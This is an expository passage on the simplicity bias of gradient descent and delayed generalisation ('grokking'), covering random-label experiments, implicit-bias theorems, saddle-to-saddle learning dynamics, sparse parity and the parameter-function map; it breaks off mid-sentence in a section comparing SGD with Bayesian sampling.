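# Simplicity bias of gradient descent and delayed generalisation after memorisation in neural networks

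## Memorising, generalising and what counts as a simple solution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show. Training changes the weights until the outputs are right on a collection of examples. Modern networks usually have so many weights that many different settings of them would get every training example right. Some of these settings amount to a lookup table that fails on new inputs, while others capture a rule that also works on new inputs. Training often finds settings that work on new inputs, and researchers still disagree about why.

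One common proposal is that gradient descent, the standard training method, favours simple solutions. In delayed generalisation, or "grokking", a network memorises its training examples and learns the rule behind them only much later, which makes it a test case for this proposal.

### How training works

Write $\theta$ for all the weights of a network together. When the task is to pick one answer from a list, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a raw score $z_c$, its logit. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

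$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}$$

The loss measures how wrong the network is. For such tasks it is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. Suppose three possible answers have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. Its probability is about 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If all three logits double, the probability rises to 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14, even though the network still chooses the same answer. So the loss can keep falling, and the weights can keep changing, long after the network gets every training example right.

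Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples.

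Training adjusts a network's weights using a set of examples called the training set. Researchers hold back other examples, the test set, to measure how well the network does on cases outside the training set. A network generalises if it does well on the test set too.

Two more terms concern the size of the weights. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a network with just two weights, 3 and 4, has norm 5. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

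$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weight decay. In plain gradient descent, weight decay has the same effect as adding to the loss a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. It is one of several regularisers, techniques meant to stop a network from fitting accidents of its training set.

### The random-label experiment

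Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) posed the puzzle in its modern form in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, so a frog might be labelled a truck. A network could then fit the labels only by memorising them. They trained standard image networks on this data with the same settings they had used with the correct labels.

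The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. These are the results with weight decay and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) switched off:

| Network | Number of weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
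| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

Zhang and colleagues found that random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. When only some of the labels in a ten-class dataset were randomised, the networks still fitted every label, and test accuracy fell steadily towards the 10% expected from guessing as the share of random labels grew.

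This was a problem for the classical explanation of generalisation, which rests on capacity, roughly the number of different labellings of the same data that a class of models can match. If a model from a low-capacity class fits the training data well, theorems guarantee that it will probably do about as well on new data from the same source. The image networks did not have low capacity. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can match any labelling of $n$ examples that consist of $d$ numbers each. For their version of CIFAR-10, that is about 102,000 weights, a small fraction of what the networks in the table had.

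Training can reach more than a small, simple part of what a network could express, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If it couldn't, it would have failed to fit the random labels, but it did fit them.

Regularisers do not fully explain why networks generalise. Inception scored 89.05% on the CIFAR-10 test set with both weight decay and data augmentation, and 85.75% with neither. Regularisers mattered more on ImageNet, where removing all of them cut test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, but that is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

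The same network can learn or memorise, so capacity does not explain the difference. The difference must come from the data together with the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. The part of that bias that comes from the training algorithm, without any penalty in the loss, is called implicit bias. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards solutions that are simple by some stated measure.

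A bias toward simple solutions would explain good test results only if the rule behind the data is simple by the same measure. If it is not, the bias can hurt. The classical theorems concern whole classes of models, whereas the newer proposals concern the simplicity of an individual solution, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that case. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found cases where the bias helps and cases where it hurts. They altered the activation function, the small nonlinear step inside each unit of a network, to suit each dataset. This gave almost no gain over the standard function in classifying images. It raised accuracy on tables of mixed data and in predicting numerical values, and there the better networks computed more complex functions.

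### What "simple" can mean

Researchers use several measures of simplicity, and these do not always agree. The main ones are:

- Small norm: the weights are small overall.
- Low rank: the network responds to only a few independent combinations of its inputs.
- Low frequency: the output changes slowly and smoothly as the input changes.
- Few inputs used: the output depends on a handful of the input values and ignores the rest.
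- Short description: a short program, or a small compressed file, is enough to reproduce the function.

Even description length depends on the choice of language, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, because a function that is short to write in one encoding may be long in another. The number of adjustable parameters can also be a misleading measure of simplicity. The family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has only one parameter, $\alpha$, yet there are arbitrarily large sets of points that these curves can split into two groups in every possible way.

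### Three claims under one name

The phrase "simplicity bias" also covers three different claims about networks.

The *order claim* is that a network learns simple functions earlier in training than complicated ones. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, analyse a clear form of it, in which the loss can stay flat for a long time, drop quickly and go flat again. On each flat stretch the network behaves like one with only a few units, and each drop brings more units into use. Whether these stages appear depends on the data and the initial weights.

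The *final-solution claim* is that training ends at a simple function among those that fit the training data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case, using datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks still had a perfect score of 1.00 after the complex features were scrambled, but scrambling the simple feature lowered the score to about 0.5, the level of guessing, which showed that they relied on the simple feature alone.

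The *random-weights claim* is about untrained networks. Many settings of the weights compute the same function (swapping two hidden units, for instance, leaves the function unchanged), and some functions take up a far larger share of the settings than others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews evidence that the probability of getting a function from random weights falls roughly exponentially as the function's description gets longer. This preference comes from the architecture, not from gradient descent.

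It is easy to support one claim with evidence for another. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), for example, defines simplicity bias as favouring simpler hypotheses among those compatible with the data, which is the final-solution claim. But part of the evidence it cites is that transformers, the architecture behind language models, learn simple interactions between inputs before complicated ones, which supports the order claim.

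The order claim can be true even if the final-solution claim is false. The final-solution claim compares only functions that fit the training data, and the functions a network passes through early in training do not yet fit it. For example, a network might learn the visible pattern in a set of partly mislabelled photographs and then fit every wrong label. Its early progress would not show whether its final fit is simpler than other perfect fits.

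In delayed generalisation, by contrast, the simpler solution comes after the more complex one. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) reports that in many studies, various measures of complexity rise while a network memorises and fall when it generalises.

In linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of weight matrices, the other two claims can hold without the random-weights claim if simplicity is measured by rank. Matrices of random numbers almost always have the highest rank their size allows, so random linear networks are not simple in this sense. But Zhang, Saxe and Latham show that gradient descent from small random weights learns solutions of increasing rank, starting with the lowest. If the rule in the data has low rank, training can also end close to a low-rank solution.

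A preference for simple functions among random networks also does not determine which solution training reaches. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 many times, varying the scale of its initial random weights. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, the network passed 99.5% training accuracy at every scale, but its test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. The network contained normalisation layers, which largely cancel the effect of weight scale on the function it computes, so the untrained networks differed much less than the trained ones. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, the spread shrank to 4.3 percentage points. The experiment shows that one architecture can reach very different solutions depending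 on its initial weights and the optimiser. It does not show that the less accurate networks were more complicated, because test accuracy does not measure simplicity.

### Delayed generalisation and its two standard tasks

Let $t_{\text{train}}$ be the first time training accuracy passes a chosen threshold, and $t_{\text{test}}$ the first time test accuracy does. Das and colleagues, for instance, count the training set as fitted at 99.5% accuracy. The delay is $t_{\text{test}} - t_{\text{train}}$. Test accuracy often lags a little, so researchers speak of delayed generalisation, or grokking, when the delay is long and test accuracy stays poor for much of it. With random labels, test accuracy never passes the threshold.

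In a typical run that Bertolotti and Cazzola show, training accuracy becomes nearly perfect within 1,000 epochs. Test accuracy stays low until about epoch 4,000, then climbs to its final level before epoch 8,000. During the plateau the network has a memorising solution, a set of weights that fits the training examples but does little or no better than chance on new ones. By the end it has a generalising solution, which gets both right. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI first reported this delayed generalisation in 2022, on small artificial tasks, and most later research has focused on two such tasks.

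Modular addition computes $a + b \bmod p$, the remainder after dividing the sum of two whole numbers by $p$. With $p = 7$, the pair 5 and 4 gives 9, which leaves remainder 2. Both numbers run from 0 to $p - 1$, so the complete task is a finite table, with 9,409 entries for $p = 97$. Researchers train a network on some of the entries and test it on the rest. A network that has only memorised its training entries can do no better than guess on the others, and will be right about once in 97 tries.

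Sparse parity uses strings of $n$ bits, of which only $k$ matter. The network must predict whether those $k$ bits add up to an odd number, without being given their positions. Suppose $n = 10$, $k = 3$ and the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 9. The string 0110100101 has 1, 1 and 0 in those positions. They sum to 2, so the answer is "even". Changing the ninth bit makes the answer "odd", but changing the third bit has no effect.

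Neither task gives partial clues when all inputs are equally likely. Knowing $a$ alone does not help predict $a + b \bmod p$, and knowing two of the three hidden bits does not help predict their parity. Whether sparse parity counts as simple also depends on the measure. The rule is simple on two of the measures above because it uses only three inputs and fits in one sentence. But changing any one of those three bits always reverses the answer, so as a function of those bits it is about as far from smooth as possible.

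## Mathematical results on which solutions gradient descent prefers

For a few kinds of network, researchers can prove which solution gradient descent reaches, or which parts of a task it learns first. These networks are much simpler than those used in practice. Many of the proofs study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, instead of gradient descent itself. The theorems also use different definitions of simplicity.

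### Regression: the smallest weights that fit

A linear regression model predicts $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose there is one training example, with input $(2, 1)$ and target 5. Every pair of weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ fits it perfectly, including $(2, 1)$, $(2.5, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input $(2, 1)$, so weights that start at zero can only move along the line through the origin and $(2, 1)$. They stop at $(2, 1)$, which has the smallest norm of any perfect fit, about 2.24.

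The same argument works for any number of examples. The gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero are always a weighted sum of those inputs too. Any two perfect fits differ by a vector at right angles to every training input, and adding such a vector to a weighted sum of the inputs always makes it longer. Gradient descent therefore ends at the minimum-norm solution.

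*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that if the weights start elsewhere, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting point. From $(0, 3)$ it would reach $(0.8, 3.4)$, which has norm 3.49. Training never changes the part of the initial weights at right angles to the data.

### Classification: the widest margin

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a correct classifier's logits grow, so no finite set of weights minimises it. The weights grow without bound, and only their direction affects the predicted class. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues worked out which direction they take in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017).

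Their main theorem concerns a linear classifier that answers $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $w \cdot x$. It assumes that some $w$ classifies every training example correctly, that the learning rate is fixed and small enough, and that the loss falls off exponentially for confident correct answers, as the logistic loss does. Then, from any starting point,

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

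where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the shortest one with $y_n\,(\hat{w} \cdot x_n) \geq 1$ for every example $x_n$ with label $y_n$. Its direction is the one with the largest margin, meaning that the boundary between the two answers lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

This happens because an example with score $q = y\,(w \cdot x)$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-q}$. If two examples have scores 1 and 2, the one nearer the boundary is weighted 2.7 times as heavily. After the weights have grown tenfold, the scores are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000, so the examples nearest the boundary end up determining the direction of the weights.

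Gradient descent converges to its final direction very slowly. The loss shrinks like $1/t$, but the distance to that direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A classifier can therefore keep changing and improving long after its training loss is tiny. However, Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that the classifier's margin on most of the training examples is good enough to be useful much earlier.

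The result depends on the loss and the optimiser. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends it to linear networks of any depth and to many losses whose tails shrink faster than any polynomial, and shows that it fails for heavier tails. The paper also proves that, for linear models with exponential loss, step sizes that grow as the gradient vanishes speed up convergence to a rate of about $\log t/\sqrt{t}$. According to Soudry and colleagues, switching to Adam changes the direction in which the weights converge.

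*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends part of this to nonlinear networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. Networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, are homogeneous if they have no bias terms (constants added inside each unit), and $L$ is then the number of layers. Lyu and Li divide the smallest score on the training set by $\|\theta\|^L$ to get a normalised margin. They assume that training has brought the loss below a threshold that guarantees every training answer is right. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin.

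This result is weaker than the linear theorem because, as Vardi notes, a point can satisfy the first-order conditions without being even a local optimum. The margin here also concerns the size of the weights, from which little can be inferred directly about the function they compute. In practice, the margin can also grow slowly. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network, a standard type for images, on handwritten digits. After 10,000 epochs, its normalised margin was about 0.00018 with a constant learning rate, compared with 0.0012 when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. Still, the theorem establishes that training keeps changing a network in a definite direction after it fits its data, and some models of delayed generalisation build on this.

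### An exact solution for two linear layers

Margins and norms describe where training ends. The order in which a network learns can be studied in a network with two linear layers, which computes $W_2 W_1 x$. It can represent only functions that a single linear layer can also represent, but it trains very differently because the two sets of weights multiply each other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved its training exactly under certain assumptions in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

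Saxe and colleagues assume gradient flow on the squared error and inputs that are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance. Learning then depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs with a strength $s$. They also assume that the initial weights line up with these modes, so that the modes don't interfere with one another.

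Each mode then has one effective weight $a$ in the first layer and one effective weight $b$ in the second. The network has learned the mode when $ab = s$, and the mode's share of the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$. If time counts steps multiplied by the learning rate, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(s - ab)$$

It follows that $a^2 - b^2$ never changes, since its derivative is $2ab(s - ab) - 2ab(s - ab) = 0$. Suppose the two weights start equal and positive, which is roughly right when both are small. They stay equal, so the product $u = ab$ equals both $a^2$ and $b^2$, and

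$$\frac{du}{dt} = a\frac{db}{dt} + b\frac{da}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(s - u) = 2u(s - u)$$

While $u$ is small, it grows in proportion to itself, slowly at first and then fast. It levels off as it nears $s$. To find the timing, separate the variables and integrate from the initial value $u_0$:

$$t = \int_{u_0}^{u} \frac{dv}{2v(s - v)} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{u\,(s - u_0)}{u_0\,(s - u)}$$

Setting $u = s/2$ gives the time at which the network has half learned the mode:

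$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right)$$

With $u_0 = 0.001$, a mode of strength 4 gets there at $t = 1.04$ and a mode of strength 1 at $t = 3.45$. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached less than 1% of its final strength. The gap between them depends on how small the initial weights are:

| Initial product $u_0$ | Half-time, $s = 4$ | Half-time, $s = 1$ | Gap |
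|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 1.04 | 3.45 | 2.42 |
| 0.000001 | 1.90 | 6.91 | 5.01 |

The preference for strong modes comes from multiplying the layers, since a single linear layer trained on the same data does not learn strong modes first. Its equation is $du/dt = s - u$, so every mode that starts from zero is half learned at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, whatever its strength.

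The network's rank rises by one with each mode it learns, which supports only the order claim. If noise in the training data creates a mode of strength 0.1, the network has half learned it at $t = 23$ and, given enough time, fits the noise completely.

The alignment assumption does not matter much. Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks starting from small random weights, and the learning curves stayed close to the formula. They also found close agreement for a network with tanh units, whose response flattens out for large inputs, but warn that this agreement probably depends on the task.

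### From saddle to saddle

If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, both derivatives are zero too, although the network has learned nothing. This is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. Small initial weights start the network near this point, and it takes time to move away.

With the two modes above, the loss starts near 8.5 and drops to about 0.5 as the network learns the strong mode. The network is then close to a second saddle, where the strong mode is fully learned and the weak mode is still near zero. The loss barely changes from about $t = 1.3$ to $t = 2.4$. Then the weak mode grows and the loss falls to zero.

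Zhang, Saxe and Latham explain why other architectures can behave in the same way. Any weights at which a narrow network would stop changing have a counterpart in a wider network, made for example by splitting one unit's contribution between two copies. Two units with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the wide network keeps behaving like a narrower one. The stages described in the previous section appear when training stays near such arrangements. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides over an image) or an attention head (a transformer component that combines information from different positions).

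They identify two reasons why training stays near these arrangements. In linear networks, strong directions in the data grow faster than weak ones, as in the calculation above. In simplified attention layers, units that start slightly larger outgrow the rest. The simplest equation with this behaviour is $dv/dt = v^2$. If two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the larger one reaches 1 at $t = 499$, when the smaller has only reached about 0.002.

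The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus because it brings the largest initial weights closer together, whereas widening a linear network had little effect. Making all the modes equally strong removed all but the first plateau in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. This account has exceptions. Networks of tanh units with small initial weights first develop rank-one weights, but nothing then holds them near a one-unit solution. Large random initial weights generally remove the stages. The analysis of training itself is partly heuristic and covers two-layer networks; for deeper networks, there are only simulations and a conjecture.

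Results for deeper networks mostly concern the escape from the first saddle. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that the best direction out of this saddle is biased towards low rank. In layer $\ell$, the largest singular value is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times every other, which is a factor of 2 at layer 16. They suggest that a full sequence of saddles follows.

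Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long networks with smooth units take to escape the first saddle. Suppose the first $r$ layers start with weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the rest start at ordinary size. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the escape take about 1.5 times as long if $r = 2$, ten times if $r = 3$ and a hundred times if $r = 4$. The total number of layers changes the escape time only by a constant factor. Rawal and DeWeese also found that a network with a single output leaves the first saddle only once, with all the features of the target growing together in fixed proportions. So even though small initial weights guarantee a delay, the network may not learn features one at a time.

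### Which parities come late

Rawal and DeWeese require the target to have some correlation with the individual inputs, which sparse parity lacks. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, study how long SGD takes to learn such functions. They write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, so the parity of three bits is the product $z_1 z_2 z_3$. Each training step uses a fresh random example of $d$ bits, only a few of which affect the target.

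Compare the parity $z_1 z_2 z_3 z_4$ with the "staircase"

$$z_1 z_2 z_3 z_4 + z_1 z_2 z_3 + z_1 z_2 + z_1$$

The staircase contains the same parity and takes longer to write down, yet it is far easier to learn. Its last term, $z_1$, gives a clear signal about bit 1. Once the network responds to bit 1, the term $z_1 z_2$ gives a clear signal about bit 2, and so on through bit 4. With the parity alone, the network must find all four bits at once, from an initial signal of size only about $d^{-3/2}$.

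The leap of a function measures the tallest step. Put the function's terms in an order, count how many new bits each term introduces, and note the largest count. The leap is the smallest value that any ordering can achieve. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function with leap $L$ takes about $d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $d = 100$, and ignoring constants as well, this gives:

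| Function | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| The four-term staircase above | 1 | 100 |
| $z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 2 | 100 |
| $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 3 | 10,000 |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

They trained a 300-neuron network on a function of 14 bits out of 100, with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 between its terms. The test error fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new group of bits. The conjecture excludes a negligible set of special cases. They prove only a version of it, for certain functions of normally distributed inputs and a two-layer network trained one layer at a time with modified gradient steps. The proof that learning happens in stages also requires the leaps to grow as training goes on.

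These results show that the order of learning need not follow description length, since a network can learn a short formula much later than a longer one that contains it. They also explain why sparse parity stays unlearned for so long. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which standard networks learned sparse parities abruptly, after roughly $n^{O(k)}$ steps for $k$ relevant bits out of $n$. Before then, a signal in the gradient had been growing steadily with no visible effect on the loss. But a network that sees fresh examples has no fixed training set to memorise, so its training and test accuracy rise together. The leap therefore explains late learning but does not by itself explain a delay between memorising and generalising. Abbe and colleagues leave training on reused examples as an open problem.

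### The kernel regime and low frequencies

When the initial weights are large, or the network is very wide and suitably scaled, training can fit the data while hardly moving any individual weight. This is the kernel regime. The network's output is then almost a linear function of the change in its weights:

$$f(x; \theta) \approx f(x; \theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

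Training becomes linear regression on fixed features, which are the entries of $\nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0)$. By the earlier result, training with squared loss then ends at the weights closest to $\theta_0$ among those that fit the training data perfectly.

The order of learning also follows. Let $e$ be the list of errors on the training examples, and define the kernel $K_{ij} = \nabla_\theta f(x_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_j)$, which measures how much a step that corrects example $j$ also changes the output on example $i$. Gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors gives

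$$\frac{de}{dt} = -Ke$$

Each eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of error that shrinks during training without changing shape. A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the network fits patterns with large eigenvalues first.

For many kernels those are the smooth patterns. Take eight inputs evenly spaced around a circle, and suppose that $K$ is 1 between an input and itself, 0.5 between neighbours and 0 otherwise. The eigenvectors are waves, and a wave with $k$ cycles around the circle has eigenvalue $1 + \cos(2\pi k/8)$:

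| Cycles around the circle | Eigenvalue | Time for the error to fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 0 | never |

Correcting the error at one point also moves the predictions at neighbouring points in the same direction. If the neighbours have errors of the same sign, as in a slow wave, this reduces their errors too. With four cycles, the errors alternate between $+1$ and $-1$, and the corrections cancel exactly. A real network's kernel is more complicated, and its smallest eigenvalues are often tiny but not zero, but the same reasoning applies whenever similar inputs have similar gradients. Das and colleagues note that networks often learn low-frequency components before high-frequency ones.

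A network in this regime has fixed features, so it can't use the lower-degree terms of a staircase function to help it learn the higher-degree ones. Abbe and colleagues cite proofs that a kernel method needs on the order of $d^D$ examples or features to learn a Boolean function of degree $D$. For the four-term staircase, that is $d^4$, or 100 million when $d = 100$.

The size of the initial weights can also determine which solution training finds. Vardi describes a model with weights $w_i = p_i^2 - q_i^2$, where every $p_i$ and $q_i$ starts at the same value $\alpha$, so the model initially outputs zero for any $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is very large, training finds the fit whose weights have the smallest Euclidean norm. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, it finds the fit whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. For the example with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$, these fits are $(2, 1)$, which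 uses both inputs, and $(2.5, 0)$, which uses only the first.

### Rank can fall while every norm grows

Researchers hoped for some time that gradient descent always minimises some norm, which they only had to identify. They tested this idea mainly on matrix completion, where one fills in the missing entries of a matrix by writing it as a product $W = W_L \cdots W_1$ and training the factors on the known entries. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that training from small initial weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values).

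Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a counterexample with just one missing entry:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} ? & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Setting the missing entry to 0 gives the smallest nuclear norm, with both singular values equal to 1. If the entry is 10, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is larger but much closer to rank one. As the entry goes to infinity, the matrix gets arbitrarily close to rank one, while every norm grows without limit.

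Razin and Cohen proved that gradient flow does this with probability at least one half, for any depth of two or more. They assume that the initial factors are balanced, meaning that successive layers match in size and direction. The determinant of $W$ then keeps its initial sign. Every exact solution has determinant $-1$, so if the determinant starts positive, training can approach the correct known entries only by making the missing entry very large.

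In this problem, low rank therefore describes the preference better than any norm does, but this doesn't carry over to all networks. Vardi cites a proof that gradient flow with squared loss has no general bias towards low-rank weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks, at least on small datasets. Even for a single ReLU neuron starting from zero, there is no function of the weights that gradient flow's solution always minimises, except one that ranks all nonzero weights equally. However, the solution's norm is at most twice the smallest possible, so an approximate rule does hold.

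### Step size and flat minima

Real training takes finite steps, which adds a preference for minima with low curvature that gradient flow lacks. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 25$, the factor is $-1.5$, so the weights overshoot by more at each step and move away from the minimum. Gradient descent can settle only where the largest curvature is at most $2/\eta$, which is 20 here. In experiments that Vardi describes, the curvature often rises to this limit and then stays near it, while the loss keeps falling unevenly.

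A flat minimum and a sharp one can compute the same function, so flatness does not guarantee simplicity. In the two-layer linear network with $s = 4$, the weights $a = b = 2$ and the weights $a = 8$, $b = 0.5$ both solve the task and compute the same function. The largest curvature at a solution is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 8 for the balanced pair and 64.25 for the other. With $\eta = 0.1$, gradient descent can stay only at the balanced pair.

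Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, ask whether stability can favour simple functions even among equally flat minima. They compare SGD with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ uphill and then takes its step using the gradient found there. As a test, they construct two-layer ReLU networks that compute the parity of two bits using $C$ of the inputs. These networks are equally flat by one standard measure, the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

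What differs is how far the training examples share the same directions of curvature, which they call coherence. If a network memorises by giving every example its own hidden neuron, the examples share none. In the constructed solutions, their bound on shared curvature halves with each extra input used. They conclude that SGD is more stable at solutions that use fewer inputs, and that SAM strengthens this preference. They then trained networks on the task and measured the results:

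| Method | Largest curvature | Coherence measure | Effective rank of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 6.78 | 133.9 | 6.17 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.01$ | 6.21 | 121.5 | 6.20 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.05$ | 4.99 | 90.3 | 6.00 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 3.83 | 65.7 | 5.60 |

Effective rank here is the number of independent directions needed to capture 90% of the variation in the features. SAM clearly found flatter solutions, but effective rank fell only slightly. Because both changed together, the experiment can't distinguish a preference for simplicity from a preference for flatness. The coherence measure also fell by half, which is hard to reconcile with Chang and Khanna's argument that SAM favours more coherent solutions. Their theory describes behaviour close to a minimum, so it can rule out solutions where training would not stay, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining solutions training will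 reach.

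## Random sampling of networks: is the preference in the architecture or in training?

Researchers can measure how much training contributes to a preference for simple solutions by comparing trained networks with random ones. They draw a network's weights at random, keep only the networks that happen to get every training example right, and measure how well these do on the test set. They then train networks of the same architecture with SGD on the same examples. If the random networks beat guessing, the cause is the architecture and the distribution of the random weights, because these networks were never trained. If the trained networks do better than the random ones, training also contributes.

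### From weights to functions

A very small network can show why random weights favour some functions over others. Take a single unit that receives two bits and answers 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ can each be $-1$, 0 or 1. Of the 27 possible settings, twelve answer 0 to every input and four answer 1 to every input. Only one computes "both bits are 1", and none computes "exactly one bit is 1". *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls the mapping from weight settings to functions the parameter-function map.

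They studied this map in a network with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. Seven bits have 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ such lists, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The network can express almost all of them. If random weights produced them equally often, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The $r$-th most common function had a probability of roughly

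$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r}$$

which is about 1.1% for the most common function and 0.0011% for the thousandth. Applied to every function, the formula implies that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although a sample of ten billion can check only the first ten or so.

The common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which reflects how well a standard compression method can shorten the list of answers (and so depends on the order of the list). Common functions also tended to have short Boolean formulas. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

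$$P(f) \leq 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ is the estimated complexity of the function and $a$ and $b$ depend on the architecture. The bound prevents complicated functions from being common, but it allows simple functions to be rare. It also doesn't prove that a given network has any bias, which is why the sampling experiment was needed.

Valle Pérez and colleagues extended their results from untrained networks to trained ones by assuming that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the training data. Most of the later debate is about this assumption.

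### Comparing SGD with the Bayesian probability

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the assumption by comparing two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits a training set $S$. One is the probability $P_{\text{SGD}}(f|S)$ that SGD ends at $f$ when it starts from random weights. The other is the Bayesian probability

$$P_B(f|S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

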